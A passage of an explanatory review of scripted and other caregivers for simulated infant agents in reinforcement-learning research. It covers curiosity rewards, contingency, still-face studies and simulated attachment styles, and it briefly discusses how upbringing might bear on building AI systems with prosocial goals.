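# Scripted, trained and human-operated caregivers for simulated infant agents

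## What does a caregiver do for a simulated infant?

A simulated infant agent is a learning program with a simulated body that starts with few skills and learns from its own experience. Developmental psychologists and AI researchers build these agents to study how babies come to explore, play and form bonds. AI safety researchers are also interested in them, because a machine's early experience may affect what it later pursues. Babies do badly without someone to look after them, so an experimenter who simulates infancy usually has to supply a caregiver too. The caregiver is a character in the simulation that responds to, protects, comforts or plays with the infant agent.

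There are four kinds of caregiver for a simulated infant. A scripted caregiver follows rules that a programmer wrote. A trained caregiver has learned its behaviour by imitating people or maximising a reward. A human-operated caregiver is a character that a person steers live. A replayed caregiver repeats recorded movements and cannot react to the infant. Which kind is suitable depends on the caregiver's purpose, which in turn depends on how the infant learns.

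### How the infant agent learns

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put their infant agent in a closed room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant has two jointed arms that swing only horizontally. It detects objects within a 120-degree field in front of it, and it senses the position of its limbs and whether something has touched an arm. Ten times per simulated second, it takes one of 13 actions: do nothing, turn left or right, move forward or back, or rotate one of four arm joints either way.

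The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is its policy. At the start the policy amounts to flailing. The reward function turns each moment of experience into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high numbers become more likely. The agent then acts under the adjusted policy, meets slightly different situations, collects new rewards, and the cycle repeats, for 20 million steps in Doyle and colleagues' main comparison. This is reinforcement learning. Nobody shows the agent a correct action at any point, so whoever writes the reward function has a great deal of say in what the agent ends up pursuing. ("Reward" is a technical word here. It means a number, and carries no claim that the program feels anything.)

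Doyle and colleagues did not reward their agent for anything in the room. The agent generates its own reward, which researchers call intrinsic reward. It has a world model that predicts the next observation from past observations and the chosen action. In one version of the reward, ten small predictors each make a prediction, and the reward is the spread among them. If the ten agree, the agent gets no reward for staying in that situation. Disagreement probably means there is something left to learn, and the policy drifts toward such situations until the predictors have learned them. Other versions reward large prediction errors, novelty, or recent improvement in prediction.

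Reward can also stand in for fear and relief. Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, shrank the infant's world to a row of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with the caregiver fixed in cell 0. The infant agent steps left, steps right or stays, and it is either happy or distressed. The farther it goes from the caregiver, the more it earns for exploring, but hazards that cause distress also become more likely, until in cell 9 they are certain. Distress costs more the longer it lasts, up to a ceiling at 30 steps. The reward at each step is

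R = α · R_env + (1 − α) · R_social

R_env is the exploration reward times β while the infant is happy, and the distress penalty times (1 − β) while it is distressed. R_social can be nonzero only in cell 0, where it is +1 if the caregiver comforts a distressed infant, 0 if the caregiver ignores it and −1 if the caregiver punishes it. The weights α and β therefore describe the infant's temperament. With both at one half, a happy infant at the far end of the row receives a reward of 0.25 for that step. An infant that has spent 30 steps in distress and is still alone receives −0.25 per step. If it has returned to cell 0, the reward is 0.25 and the distress ends when the caregiver comforts it, but the reward is −0.75 when the caregiver punishes it.

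This world is so small that the policy can be read off a table. For every situation s and action a, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward still to come, and after each step it corrects the estimate by the standard rule of Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. The discount γ, which Zhou and colleagues set at 0.99, shrinks later rewards, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. With this discount, a step toward the caregiver is still credited for comfort that arrives several steps later. The agent begins by acting entirely at random, and the random share of its actions falls to 5% during training.

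### The caregiver's jobs

A caregiver's most basic job is to meet the infant's needs. If a designer gives the infant agent an energy level that runs down and no means of finding food, a caregiver has to feed it. The next job is to protect the infant, either by keeping hazards away or by serving as a location where hazards are rare, as in Zhou and colleagues' row of cells.

Comfort shortens distress that has already begun. In the row of cells, a comforted infant is happy again at the next step. Without comfort, the infant calms down by chance, with a probability per step that Zhou and colleagues varied from 0.02 to 0.2. The average wait is therefore 50 steps at the lowest probability and five at the highest (one divided by the probability). The same caregiver helps some infants far more than others, so any claim about what a caregiver teaches has to take the infant's own characteristics into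 account.

A caregiver can also make the environment respond to the infant agent. Doyle and colleagues' infant agent can knock a ball with its arms but cannot pick one up, whereas the caregiver can fetch balls and throw them. The researchers think the infant agent probably first sees a ball move because the caregiver moved it. If the caregiver throws a ball when the infant agent points, then pointing, which has almost no physical effect of its own, leads to a lot of movement. This creates many chances for reward if the agent is rewarded for encountering things it cannot yet predict.

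And a caregiver can be someone to attach to, which takes more explaining.

### Attachment

Attachment is a lasting preference for a particular caregiver, which an infant shows by seeking that caregiver when distressed. The psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory. Its central idea is that the caregiver serves as a secure base. An infant who can count on the caregiver feels free to explore, and returns when something goes wrong.

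Ainsworth's laboratory test, the Strange Situation, suits infants of about 12 to 18 months. The parent leaves the infant in an unfamiliar room and later returns, while observers watch how the infant copes, especially at the reunion. They sort infants into four attachment styles. As Zhou and colleagues summarise them, a secure infant is upset by the separation but takes comfort from the reunion. An avoidant infant may show no distress when the parent leaves. An anxious-resistant infant is distressed and stays distressed after the parent returns. A disorganised infant fits none of these patterns and shows no consistent way of coping.

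Psychologists have argued for decades about where attachment styles come from. Some hold that infants learn them from how sensitively the caregiver treats them. Others put more weight on temperament, and point out that an infant who startles easily and calms slowly might cling to any parent. The dispute is hard to settle with real families because nobody can assign a baby a neglectful mother or a calm temperament for an experiment. There is some evidence that attachment includes learned expectations. Zhou and colleagues describe studies in which infants watched an animated "child" become separated from its "caregiver". Infants whom testers had classed as secure seemed to expect the caregiver shape to go back, and insecure infants differed. But the researchers could not choose which infants were secure. In a simulation, an experimenter can set the caregiver's behavior and the infant's temperament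 separately and run every combination.

The word "particular" in the definition matters for such work because an infant agent that runs to the only caregiver in its world may prefer that caregiver, or may just be seeking relief from any caregiver.

### Contingency

If infants learn from how a caregiver treats them, experimenters need a measure of the treatment. The most useful one is contingency, which is how much the infant's own act changes the probability that the caregiver responds:

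contingency = P(response given the infant's act) − P(response without it)

Suppose an observer splits a play session into 100 short intervals, and the infant babbles in 20 of them. An attentive caregiver speaks in 16 of those 20, a rate of 0.8, and in 8 of the other 80, a rate of 0.1. The contingency is the difference between the two rates, 0.7. A caregiver who chatters almost constantly might speak in 18 of the 20 babbling intervals and 72 of the other 80. Both rates are 0.9, so the contingency is zero. This caregiver gives the infant more stimulation, speaking in 90 intervals rather than 24, but the infant's babbling has no influence on whether the caregiver speaks.

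The score can also fall below zero if the caregiver speaks mostly when the infant is quiet. It depends on the observer's choices, such as how long an interval lasts and what counts as a response, so two published scores may not be comparable.

Responsiveness, unlike contingency, is how promptly and suitably a caregiver answers the infant's signals. A caregiver who shouts every time the infant cries, and at no other time, has a perfect contingency of 1 but is a bad caregiver. Psychologists often speak of sensitivity, which in *Mutual Sensitivity Between Caregivers Predicts Infant Affective State During Video Chat* (2026) means a caregiver's warmth and responsiveness to the child. Sensitivity is a key predictor of how children fare in the long run. Suitability is much harder to program into an artificial caregiver than contingency. A rule such as "if the infant points, throw the ball" is enough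 to make a caregiver contingent, and experimenters can easily adjust the contingency, as Doyle and colleagues did when they varied the chance of a response from 1% to 99%.

A caregiver that responds every time is not necessarily the best design. Beier and Carey (2013) discuss the psychologist Watson's suggestion that infants from about four months prefer contingency that is high but imperfect, and that this preference steers them toward other people. This seems plausible, because a baby's own hand moves every time the baby moves it, while a parent responds often but sometimes misses. If Watson is right, a caregiver script that never fails to respond may resemble a limb or a light switch more than a person.

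Ordinary mothers also respond far less often than they could. For *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication*, researchers invited mothers to engage socially with their babies, filmed them through the first nine weeks, and coded the exchanges in fine detail. The mothers responded contingently to only a minority of the infants' acts, and only a small proportion of what the mothers did was a response to the infant. The babies nonetheless became more socially expressive, particularly after three weeks. The researchers found no support for the idea that frequent responses drive this growth by reinforcing it. That result covers very young babies and one kind of behaviour, but it is a reason not to treat response rate as the only thing that matters in a caregiver.

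### What happens when the response stops

One of the sturdier findings in developmental psychology is that infants notice when a caregiver stops responding. Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced the still-face procedure in 1978. The infant sits facing the mother, who plays normally for two minutes, then keeps a blank face and stops responding for two minutes, and then resumes playing. According to *Intersubjectivity*, infants typically try to win her back by smiling, gesturing and vocalising. When that fails, they become distressed, look away, and may turn their heads or arch their backs. Most cheer up when she resumes, though often with some hesitation. Tronick's group interpreted the reaction as a response to a contradiction, because the mother sits as if available to play but her face shows that she is not.

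Meta-analysts who reviewed more than 80 studies confirmed that, on average, infants smile and look less, and show more distress, during the still face, whatever their sex or the length of the episodes. They also found that infants who stayed in better spirits during the still face were more often securely attached at one year. *Universality without uniformity* reports that three-month-olds in Münster, Germany, and in Kichwa communities in rural Ecuador looked less at an experimenter whose face went blank. The drop was larger in Ecuador (an effect size of 1.78, against 1.00 in Münster), which the researchers had not expected.

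*The effect of still-face paradigm on infant behavior* reports tests of 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese four-month-olds with both parents. The groups showed the classic drop in smiling and gaze, but only a minority of individual infants followed the expected pattern from start to finish. So an infant agent can resemble a real baby even if it doesn't protest when its caregiver's face goes blank.

The still face also has a flaw as a test of contingency. The mother's voice, movement and expression vanish along with her responses, so a baby might object to the frozen face itself rather than to its loss of influence. Murray and Trevarthen pioneered a stricter method, the double-video procedure, in which mother and infant see each other through cameras and television screens. After a period of live interaction, the experimenter plays the infant a recording of the mother from that period. Her face, voice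 and warmth are the same as before, but they no longer depend on what the infant is doing. Under the formula, the still-faced mother scores zero because she never responds, and the recorded mother scores about zero because she "responds" equally often whatever the infant does.

Studies of this kind suggest that infants can tell a live exchange from a recording of one, and Doyle and colleagues cite work by Nadel and colleagues (1999) with two-month-olds as evidence of how early this sensitivity appears. Because the recording has to come after the live exchange it copies, an infant who fusses during the playback may just be tired, and the experimenter needs a second live stretch afterwards to rule that out. According to *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”*, only a human reacts flexibly enough to supply the live half, which makes it hard to separate contingency from everything else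 about a human partner. An artificial caregiver avoids this problem, since its designer can change the contingency and keep the body and movements the same.

Contingency also affects what infants learn, beyond their mood. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) describes an experiment on the babbling of nine-month-olds. Some mothers answered each babble with a vowel or a word. For the other infants, experimenters played recordings of the mother's responses out of step with the babbling. Infants who got timely answers reshaped their babbling toward the mother's sounds, producing more vowels after vowels and more consonant–vowel syllables after words. Infants who heard the mistimed recordings did not, even though they also heard the mother's speech, so this is better evidence than fussing.

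Terrace and colleagues also describe twelve laboratory sessions in which English-learning nine-month-olds met speakers of Mandarin. Infants normally lose the ability to hear foreign speech contrasts between six and twelve months. Those who met the speakers in person kept it for Mandarin, but video or audio recordings of the same speakers did not preserve it. A live visitor differs from a recording in more ways than contingency, so we cannot tell from this experiment which difference mattered, but the result is discouraging for anyone considering a replayed caregiver.

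### Why AI safety researchers care

The question reached AI safety through a proposal about how to build machines with decent motives. People have innate social drives, built-in tendencies to find contact, approval or another's welfare rewarding. The proposal is to work out how those drives operate in the human brain, write something like them into an AI system's reward function (leaving out spite and the lust for power, if the parts come apart cleanly), and then give the system a fitting upbringing. As a formula:

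suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = prosocial goals

Advocates of this approach argue that an agent needs both social drives and a good upbringing. Upbringing alone is not enough. Some people who raised wolves or chimpanzees kindly from birth have been badly hurt by them, and an agent whose reward function counts only paperclips would learn from loving parents how to get more paperclips. Drives alone are not enough either, because children raised in different cultures come to hold different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can harm children badly. Nobody yet understands human social drives well enough to copy them, so how to build them into an agent is an open research problem.

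The caregiver belongs to the second term, but people disagree about how much it matters there and what kind of social experience is important. Some expect the effects of childhood to mostly fade in an agent that keeps learning in the real world. One view of social experience is that children learn mostly by watching people and less from back-and-forth interaction. If so, recordings might supply most of an upbringing at a fraction of the cost. The Mandarin sessions are evidence against this for speech sounds at nine months, but that result may not apply to motives.

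## How does a hand-scripted caregiver work, and what does an agent learn from it?

Hand-written rules are the simplest way to build a caregiver that can react. The programmer decides what the caregiver responds to and how, and the infant agent has to discover these rules by acting. Doyle and colleagues scripted the caregiver in their room with two balls, then tested what infant agents with different motives learned about it.

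### Three games and one trigger

An episode in the room lasts 2,000 steps, or 200 simulated seconds, after which the simulator returns everything to its starting position. The caregiver begins each episode by standing and watching the infant until the infant points. For the script to register a point, the infant must turn its body toward an object, hold one arm straight out in front and keep that posture for five steps (half a second). The caregiver's response depends on the object.

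If the infant points at the caregiver, the caregiver plays hide-and-seek. It walks to a spot behind the infant, waits until the infant looks at it, then moves to another spot behind the infant. If the infant points at the pink ball, the caregiver fetches the ball, stops a set distance away, waits for the infant to look and rolls the ball over. After a fixed pause, it fetches the ball and starts again. If the infant points at the green ball, the caregiver throws it around the room, chases it and throws it again, whether or not the infant is watching. If the infant never points, the caregiver stares at it for the whole episode.

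A hand-scripted caregiver is what programmers call a state machine. It is always in one of a few states, and a short list of events moves it between them. It does not learn, and it carries nothing over from one episode to the next.

The infant receives the position, orientation and velocity of each object in view. The caregiver appears in the same format as the balls, with nothing to mark it as a person. Calling the infant's gesture "pointing" therefore overstates what it is doing, because to the infant the gesture is a posture that sometimes makes things move.

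The infant's world model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. It also keeps an explicit estimate of every object's position, so the infant can keep track of a caregiver who has moved behind it. In training, the model predicts 30 steps in a row from the infant's actions, and the learning algorithm penalises the squared error on whatever was in view. The policy takes the world model's state as input instead of the raw observation.

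### Which kinds of curiosity find the caregiver

In their first experiment, Doyle and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards. One is the disagreement among ten predictors, described in the previous section. The surprise reward, which they call "adversarial", is the size of the world model's prediction error. The novelty reward uses random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of another whose random weights never change. It copies badly on observations that were rare in its training, so the copying error measures how unfamiliar a situation is.

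The other two rewards measure learning progress, meaning how much better the world model predicts than an older version of itself. In δ-progress, the older version is a copy from a fixed number of steps ago, and in γ-progress, its weights are a running average of past weights.

Doyle and colleagues trained three infants with each reward for about 10,000 episodes and compared them with infants that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant set off each game.

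| Infant's reward | Hide-and-seek | Roll | Chase | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Surprise | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| δ-progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| γ-progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Infants that move at random serve as the baseline. They start a game, usually hide-and-seek, in about two episodes out of five. They barely leave their starting position, so this rate probably reflects where the caregiver happens to stand when an episode begins. Infants driven by novelty or disagreement start games in more than twice as many episodes, and they also play the chase game, which random infants almost never start. Infants driven by δ-progress start games no more often than random ones. Those driven by γ-progress do so far less often, so a curious infant can interact with its caregiver less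 than one with no motives.

Infants that played more games also explored more widely. Doyle and colleagues scored how evenly each infant covered the room, on a scale where 100 is perfectly even. Disagreement infants scored 93 and novelty infants 87, against 45 for surprise, around 40 for the two progress rewards and 5 for random movement. Play also developed differently under the two successful rewards. Novelty infants kept a fairly steady mix of games throughout training, while disagreement infants shifted from one game to another.

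Almost all of the surprise infants' play was the roll game, and they spent most of it knocking the ball back and forth between their own arms, so the table makes them look more sociable than they were. A ball bouncing between two moving arms is very hard to predict, and the infant's world model never got good at it, even with a lot of practice, so the reward never ran out. Researchers call this the white-noise problem, because an agent rewarded for surprise would watch television static forever. The caregiver made things worse because it kept fetching the ball, whereas a parent would probably have got bored or taken the ball away.

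To test what the infants had learned, Doyle and colleagues cut 2,000 snippets from each infant's lifetime and had every world model predict ten steps ahead in the other infants' snippets. The novelty and disagreement infants predicted better than the surprise, γ-progress and random infants, in a comparison that left out one outlier each from the surprise and γ-progress groups. But the δ-progress infants also did well, although they had played few games and seen little of the room. That result doesn't fit well with the idea that play with the caregiver is what builds a good model of the world, but with only three infants per reward, it's hard to say how strongly it counts against it.

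### A less attentive caregiver

The second experiment used the same room and games but varied how often the caregiver responded. At the start of each episode, a random draw determined whether the caregiver would respond to pointing during that episode. Each infant trained with a fixed probability of a responsive caregiver, set at 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%. All the infants used the disagreement reward, because Doyle and colleagues did not have the computing power to repeat the experiment with the other rewards. Each infant trained for 10 million steps, about 5,000 episodes, so an infant at the 1% setting met a responsive caregiver in perhaps 50 episodes.

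They then split each world model's prediction error into separate errors for the infant's own body, each of the two balls, and the caregiver. They tested every model on snippets from infants with attentive caregivers (95% and 99%) and from infants with inattentive ones (1% and 5%).

Infants with an inattentive caregiver had trouble predicting their own bodies. They had little else to explore, so they explored their arms. Infants with an attentive caregiver instead had trouble predicting the balls and the caregiver.

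Infants with attentive caregivers were much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in busy episodes, and only slightly worse in quiet ones. This pattern held early and late in training. In predicting their own bodies, the gains and losses were about equal.

The result is real, but its lopsidedness may come partly from how error was measured. Doyle and colleagues compared absolute errors, which are small to begin with when a caregiver stands still and the balls lie on the floor. An infant could get proportionally worse at these quiet scenes and the graph would hardly show it. Each model also had an advantage on snippets from infants that had grown up as it did.

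### How contingent is this caregiver?

In the contingency formula, the infant's act is a completed point and the caregiver's response is the start of a game. No game starts without a point, so the probability of a response without the act is zero. The contingency therefore equals the probability that the caregiver answers a point, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. The programmer sets this probability in the code, whereas psychologists have to estimate it for real mothers from film.

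The percentage can be misleading because the simulator decided once per episode, before the infant had done anything, whether the caregiver would respond. At the 80% setting, the caregiver answers the infant's pointing in four out of five episodes and never responds in the rest. The contingency within a single episode is therefore either 1 or 0. This resembles a parent who is attentive on some days and absent on others, so it provides little evidence about Watson's suggestion that babies prefer a partner who sometimes fails to respond.

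Once a game has begun, it also runs largely by itself. If the infant points at the green ball 20 seconds into the episode, the caregiver throws the ball for the remaining 180 seconds regardless of what the infant does. During that time, the contingency between the infant's actions and the throws is about zero. In hide-and-seek and the roll game, however, the caregiver keeps waiting for the infant to look, so looking matters instead of pointing once the game starts. The infant gets the same score in all of these games, even though the caregiver stops responding to it in the throwing game.

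The most serious problem is that the attentive caregiver both responds to the infant and fills the room with moving balls, while the inattentive caregiver mostly stands still. Doyle and colleagues attribute their result to contingency, but the amount of movement could explain it just as well.

A control from another simulation would help to separate the two. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) simulates a classic experiment in which a baby's movements set off a mobile. The researchers recorded the feedback that model infants produced and replayed it to a control group, so both groups got the same amount at the same strength. The model infants that controlled the feedback moved more than the control group, as real babies do, though by a somewhat smaller margin. A similar test in Doyle and colleagues' room would record the caregiver's behavior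 as one infant activated it, then replay it to another infant that could not influence it.

Even with that control, the experiments would not test attachment, because the infants are never hungry, frightened or hurt, and they have only one caregiver, so they can't prefer one over another. Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity without social reward. In one sense they're right, since infants with no interest in people did learn to start games with a caregiver. But a machine that launched balls whenever the infants pointed would probably have held their attention equally well.

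Such an infant is far from caring about its caregiver. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that a child whose learning depends only on its own reward will behave the same way in two worlds that differ only in what counts as harm to others. So if Doyle and colleagues declared that being hit by a ball hurts the caregiver, but left the infant's observations and reward alone, the infant would not change. The same paper proposes a "mother" who is present only during upbringing and teaches the child a separate measure of care. This measure limits which actions the child may take, and the child's own reward cannot alter it.

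### An adult robot that only imitates

A much older experiment used an even smaller script. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a play mat with a toy it could bite, a hanging toy it could bash, and a second AIBO, the "adult". The robots were physical, but the learner started with as little knowledge as a simulated infant agent. The adult's only behaviour was to repeat, at a lower pitch, any sound the young robot made while looking toward it.

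The young robot's reward was learning progress, which it measured separately for each kind of situation. It sorted its experience into regions, kept a record of its prediction errors in each, and compared the recent average error with the average 15 predictions earlier:

progress = earlier average error − recent average error

If the error in a region has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, the reward there is 0.15. If the error has stayed at 0.90 because the situation is pure noise, or at 0.01 because the robot has mastered it, the reward is zero. Unlike the infants rewarded for surprise, the robot therefore has no incentive to keep seeking out noise. The robot chose the action with the best expected progress about 65% of the time and otherwise acted at random.

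The agent's behaviour went through stages over roughly half a day. It first moved at random, then tried one kind of action at a time on the wrong things, such as barking at the biteable toy or trying to bite the adult, which was out of reach. Later it bit what it could bite and bashed what it could bash. Finally it settled into making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies. Oudeyer and Kaplan attribute this order to the fact that pitch and duration vary continuously, so they take longer to learn than a bite that either works or doesn't. Most runs ended the same way, though no two were identical.

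Oudeyer and Kaplan say that the experiment is a tool for thinking, not a model of child development. They also raise the objection that the designers had in effect built a communication channel, because the only thing the robot's voice could do in this world was make the adult answer. They reply that the robot did not know this and had to find it out. That is a fair point about how the robot learned, but it doesn't address what the robot ended up learning, since the mat offered only a few learnable things and conversation was the hardest of them.

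This adult's contingency depends on how an observer defines the act. If the act is making a sound while facing the adult, the contingency is 1. If the act is making any sound, and the robot faces the adult for a quarter of its sounds, the contingency is 0.25. As the robot learns where to look, the 0.25 rises toward 1 although the script stays the same, so a caregiver's measured contingency depends partly on the infant's behavior.

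Learning progress led the agent to the caregiver here but away from it in Doyle and colleagues' room. The methods differ in many ways, but timing is a plausible reason. The adult robot responds immediately, whereas Doyle and colleagues' infant must hold a posture for half a second and then wait while the caregiver walks somewhere. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes work by Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero that also suggests timing matters. In that work, a simulated robot learned invented words for its needs and for the objects that satisfied them. How well it learned depended on the caregiver's contingency and on how soon the caregiver responded.

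### SEDRo's mother

*Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (Mondol, Pothula and Park, 2020), from the University of Texas at Arlington, describes the scripted mother character in SEDRo, a simulated environment that takes a baby from the womb to twelve months of age.

*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) simulates a baby's development in four stages: fetus, immobile, crawling and walking. The fetus sees nothing. After birth the baby is in a small house with its mother and some toys, and at first it sees clearly only at close range. Its joints start out too weak for walking and grow stronger over time. It has 2,110 touch sensors, about half of them on its head. The environment gives no rewards. The baby receives a number for how much food is in its stomach, and the designer of its learning mechanism must decide whether an empty stomach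 is bad.

The scripted mother feeds the baby at set times and when it cries from hunger. She holds toys up, looks at them and names them, and when the baby is older she names whatever it touches. Mondol and colleagues could not yet give the baby sound, so she speaks in letters, one per time frame, each encoded as a row of 26 numbers. They acknowledge that this loses the tone and rhythm that make baby talk distinctive.

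Feeding a baby on a schedule lowers the contingency between crying and being fed. Suppose the baby cries in 4 of the day's 24 hours and is fed each time, while the schedule feeds it in 5 of the other 20. The contingency is the probability of being fed in an hour with crying minus the probability in an hour without, or 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Without the schedule it rises to 1, although the baby eats less often.

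To make each scene, the researchers pick an interaction from the literature on child development, write a scenario, record actors performing it with motion-capture cameras, and add the recording to the environment with a schedule. They admit that programming a mother for every situation is "intractable", so they stop at twelve months, on the grounds that until then the talk between mother and baby goes mostly in one direction. That seems too convenient, because in the babbling experiment with nine-month-olds, the timing of the mothers' answers changed what the babies said. SEDRo's mother can answer a coo, so she might manage well-timed answers, but she cannot hold an exchange in which each turn depends on the one before.

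Both SEDRo papers describe work in progress and report no results from an agent raised in the simulated environment. They are mostly useful for showing how quickly a caregiver script grows when its author tries to make it behave like a parent.

### Scripts that adjust to the learner

Doyle and colleagues' caregiver requires the infant to point for half a second throughout training. Parents are usually more lenient with beginners. The review *Less is More* (2025) describes a 2018 model in which the caregiver accepts vague pointing at first and becomes a little stricter after every success, a rule no harder to write than a fixed threshold. Learning was faster than with a caregiver who was strict from the start.

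*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) gave the script a record of what the learner had already done. The learner is a simulated robot arm that can put five blocks into about 70,000 different arrangements. It sets its own goals, but only from arrangements it has already come across, so on its own it never discovers a tower of four or five.

The scripted partner has a map of every block arrangement, with links between those that differ by moving one block, and a list of the ones the learner has reached. When the partner steps in, it proposes an arrangement the learner has reached that is linked to one it hasn't. If the learner builds the first, the partner proposes the second. If the learner fails to build the second, it remembers the pair and practises alone later.

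The learner needed the partner's help in only 0.2% of episodes to master all the types of arrangement that Akakzia and colleagues tested. Learners with this little help struggled without the solitary practice. More help made learning faster, but only up to a point. Learners with a partner in 5% or 20% of episodes improved faster than those that had one in every episode. Two automatic methods for choosing goals from what the learner already knew could not replace the partner.

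These results, from five runs per condition, suggest that what a caregiver responds to may matter more than how often it responds. Doyle and colleagues varied only the frequency of response. But the partner in *Help Me Explore* has advantages that no parent has. It knows everything there is to learn and everything the learner has done, and it passes goals to the learner in a code that the learner understands perfectly. It also has no body and offers no comfort. It is closer to a tutor than a caregiver, and its method would be hard to use in a room where nobody can list all the possible activities in advance.

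*Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) describes a parent agent with a more realistic gap in its knowledge. It starts out knowing correctly what each action does to a body, for example that eating fills the stomach, but it must learn to tell from the infant's signals whether the infant is hungry. The infant can feel its own state but doesn't know what would improve it. The parent is therefore only half scripted, because its designers scripted the facts that are easy to write down and left it to learn how to read the infant, which is the hard part of being responsive.

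### What scripting is good for

The six caregivers in Doyle and colleagues' second experiment differed only in one probability, whereas six human mothers would always differ in other ways too. A script also behaves the same way in its ten-thousandth episode as in its first, and other researchers can run it again years later.

Recorded caregiver movements are as repeatable as scripted ones, which makes controlled comparisons possible. Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, recorded an actor holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll, then replayed her movements through a simulated adult body holding a simulated baby. When they replaced the newborn with a two-month-old and kept the adult's movements the same, the caregiver touched the baby's torso more and its legs less in several of the holds. Only the baby's size could explain the difference. However,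 the simulated baby is limp and the caregiver cannot perceive it. Vaculinova and Hoffmann say that studying a real exchange would require both partners to generate their own movements and respond to each other. Most infant simulators have no caregiver with a body, so scripts for soothing by touch have yet to be written.

*The SocialAI School* (2023), which offers software for building small social worlds, defends scripted partners as a first step because an agent that can't follow a scripted partner's gaze or learn from its pointing in a simple room is unlikely to cope with people. This is a reasonable case for using scripts to test whether an agent has a particular skill, but it is less convincing for raising an infant agent, because a curious infant will eventually exhaust the script. Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that a situation stops being interesting once the learner can predict it,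 and a caregiver with three games will become predictable. Researchers would then be unable to tell whether the infant had lost interest in its caregiver or in the games.

A subtler problem is that the designer's choice of trigger determines which gesture the infant learns. In Doyle and colleagues' room, an infant that sticks out an arm for half a second gets a playmate, while one that reaches or turns its head gets no response. We can't conclude much from their infants' "pointing", because the script ignored everything else. If it had responded to head-shaking instead, the infants would have learned to shake their heads.

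A hand-scripted caregiver suits experiments on how a particular kind of treatment affects an infant, because the designer should decide how the caregiver behaves. A neglectful or punishing caregiver takes no more effort to script than a kind one.

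## Do scripted parenting styles produce recognisable attachment styles?

Attachment theorists associate consistently responsive parenting with secure infants, rejecting parenting with avoidant ones, and unpredictable parenting with anxious-resistant ones. Zhou and colleagues scripted one caregiver of each kind for their row of ten cells. Infant agents that were bad at calming themselves developed something like the expected style, while those that calmed down easily behaved much the same whoever looked after them.

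### Three caregivers in cell 0

One of the three caregivers always comforts a distressed infant that comes to cell 0, and another punishes any infant that comes. The third, inconsistent caregiver has a 10% chance of comforting the infant at each step and otherwise ignores it, so an infant that waits beside it will eventually be comforted. In Doyle and colleagues' room, the caregiver's behaviour was instead chosen at random once for the whole episode.

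Contingency is a poor way to tell these caregivers apart. When the infant is distressed and the act is coming to cell 0, the comforting caregiver scores 1 and the inconsistent one 0.1. The punishing caregiver also scores 1, because coming to cell 0 always brings punishment and staying away never does.

Two rules move the infant between moods:

P(distressed next | happy now) = 1 if the caregiver punishes it in cell 0, otherwise h(x)

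P(happy next | distressed now) = 1 if the caregiver comforts it in cell 0, otherwise p

Here h(x) is the chance of a hazard in cell x, and p is the infant's probability of calming down by itself, which Zhou and colleagues call self-regulation. They made h(x) proportional to x + e^(0.4x) and scaled it to reach 1 in cell 9. The chance of a hazard is about 9% per step in cell 2, 27% in cell 5 and 71% in cell 8. The exploration reward follows the same curve, so an infant in cell 5 earns 27% of the top reward per step. Because of the hazards, it stays happy there for fewer than four steps on average.

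The penalty for distress is proportional to d + e^(0.2d), where d is the number of steps the distress has lasted. The penalty is about 2% of its 30-step maximum after five steps, 4% after ten and 17% after twenty, so an infant that recovers quickly receives little penalty from hazards.

Zhou and colleagues trained each infant for 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, and repeated every combination of infant and caregiver ten times with different random numbers. Each episode starts with a happy infant in cell 0, so the punishing caregiver upsets its infant at the start of every episode. At the end of training, they recorded each infant's average cell while happy and while distressed.

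### Which styles appeared

In the first experiment, all the infants had the same weights for exploration, distress and the caregiver's treatment (α and β were both one half). They differed in their probability of self-regulation, which took nine values from 0.02 to 0.2. Testing each value with three caregivers and ten repeats gave 270 infants. Their behaviour split at a probability of about 0.09, at which an infant alone takes 11 steps on average to calm down.

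Below the split, the infants' behaviour depended a lot on the caregiver. Infants with the comforting caregiver walked out to explore, came back when something upset them, got comfort at once and set off again. Zhou and colleagues call this cluster secure. Infants with the inconsistent caregiver did much the same but had to wait in cell 0 until comfort came, so their average position while distressed was closer to the caregiver. Zhou and colleagues call this cluster insecure anxious.

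Infants with the punishing caregiver kept away from cell 0 even when distressed, and Zhou and colleagues call them insecure avoidant. With no one to shorten their distress, they explored very cautiously to avoid hazards. When they did become distressed, they wandered. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty is the same in every cell away from the caregiver, so the infant has no reason to prefer one direction.

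Infants above the split stayed between cells 5 and 9 in both moods, with all three caregivers. They collected exploration rewards, and when a hazard struck they waited for the distress to pass. This behaviour doesn't closely match any traditional attachment style, so the cluster is called high self-regulation.

### Why a calm infant reveals so little about its caregiver

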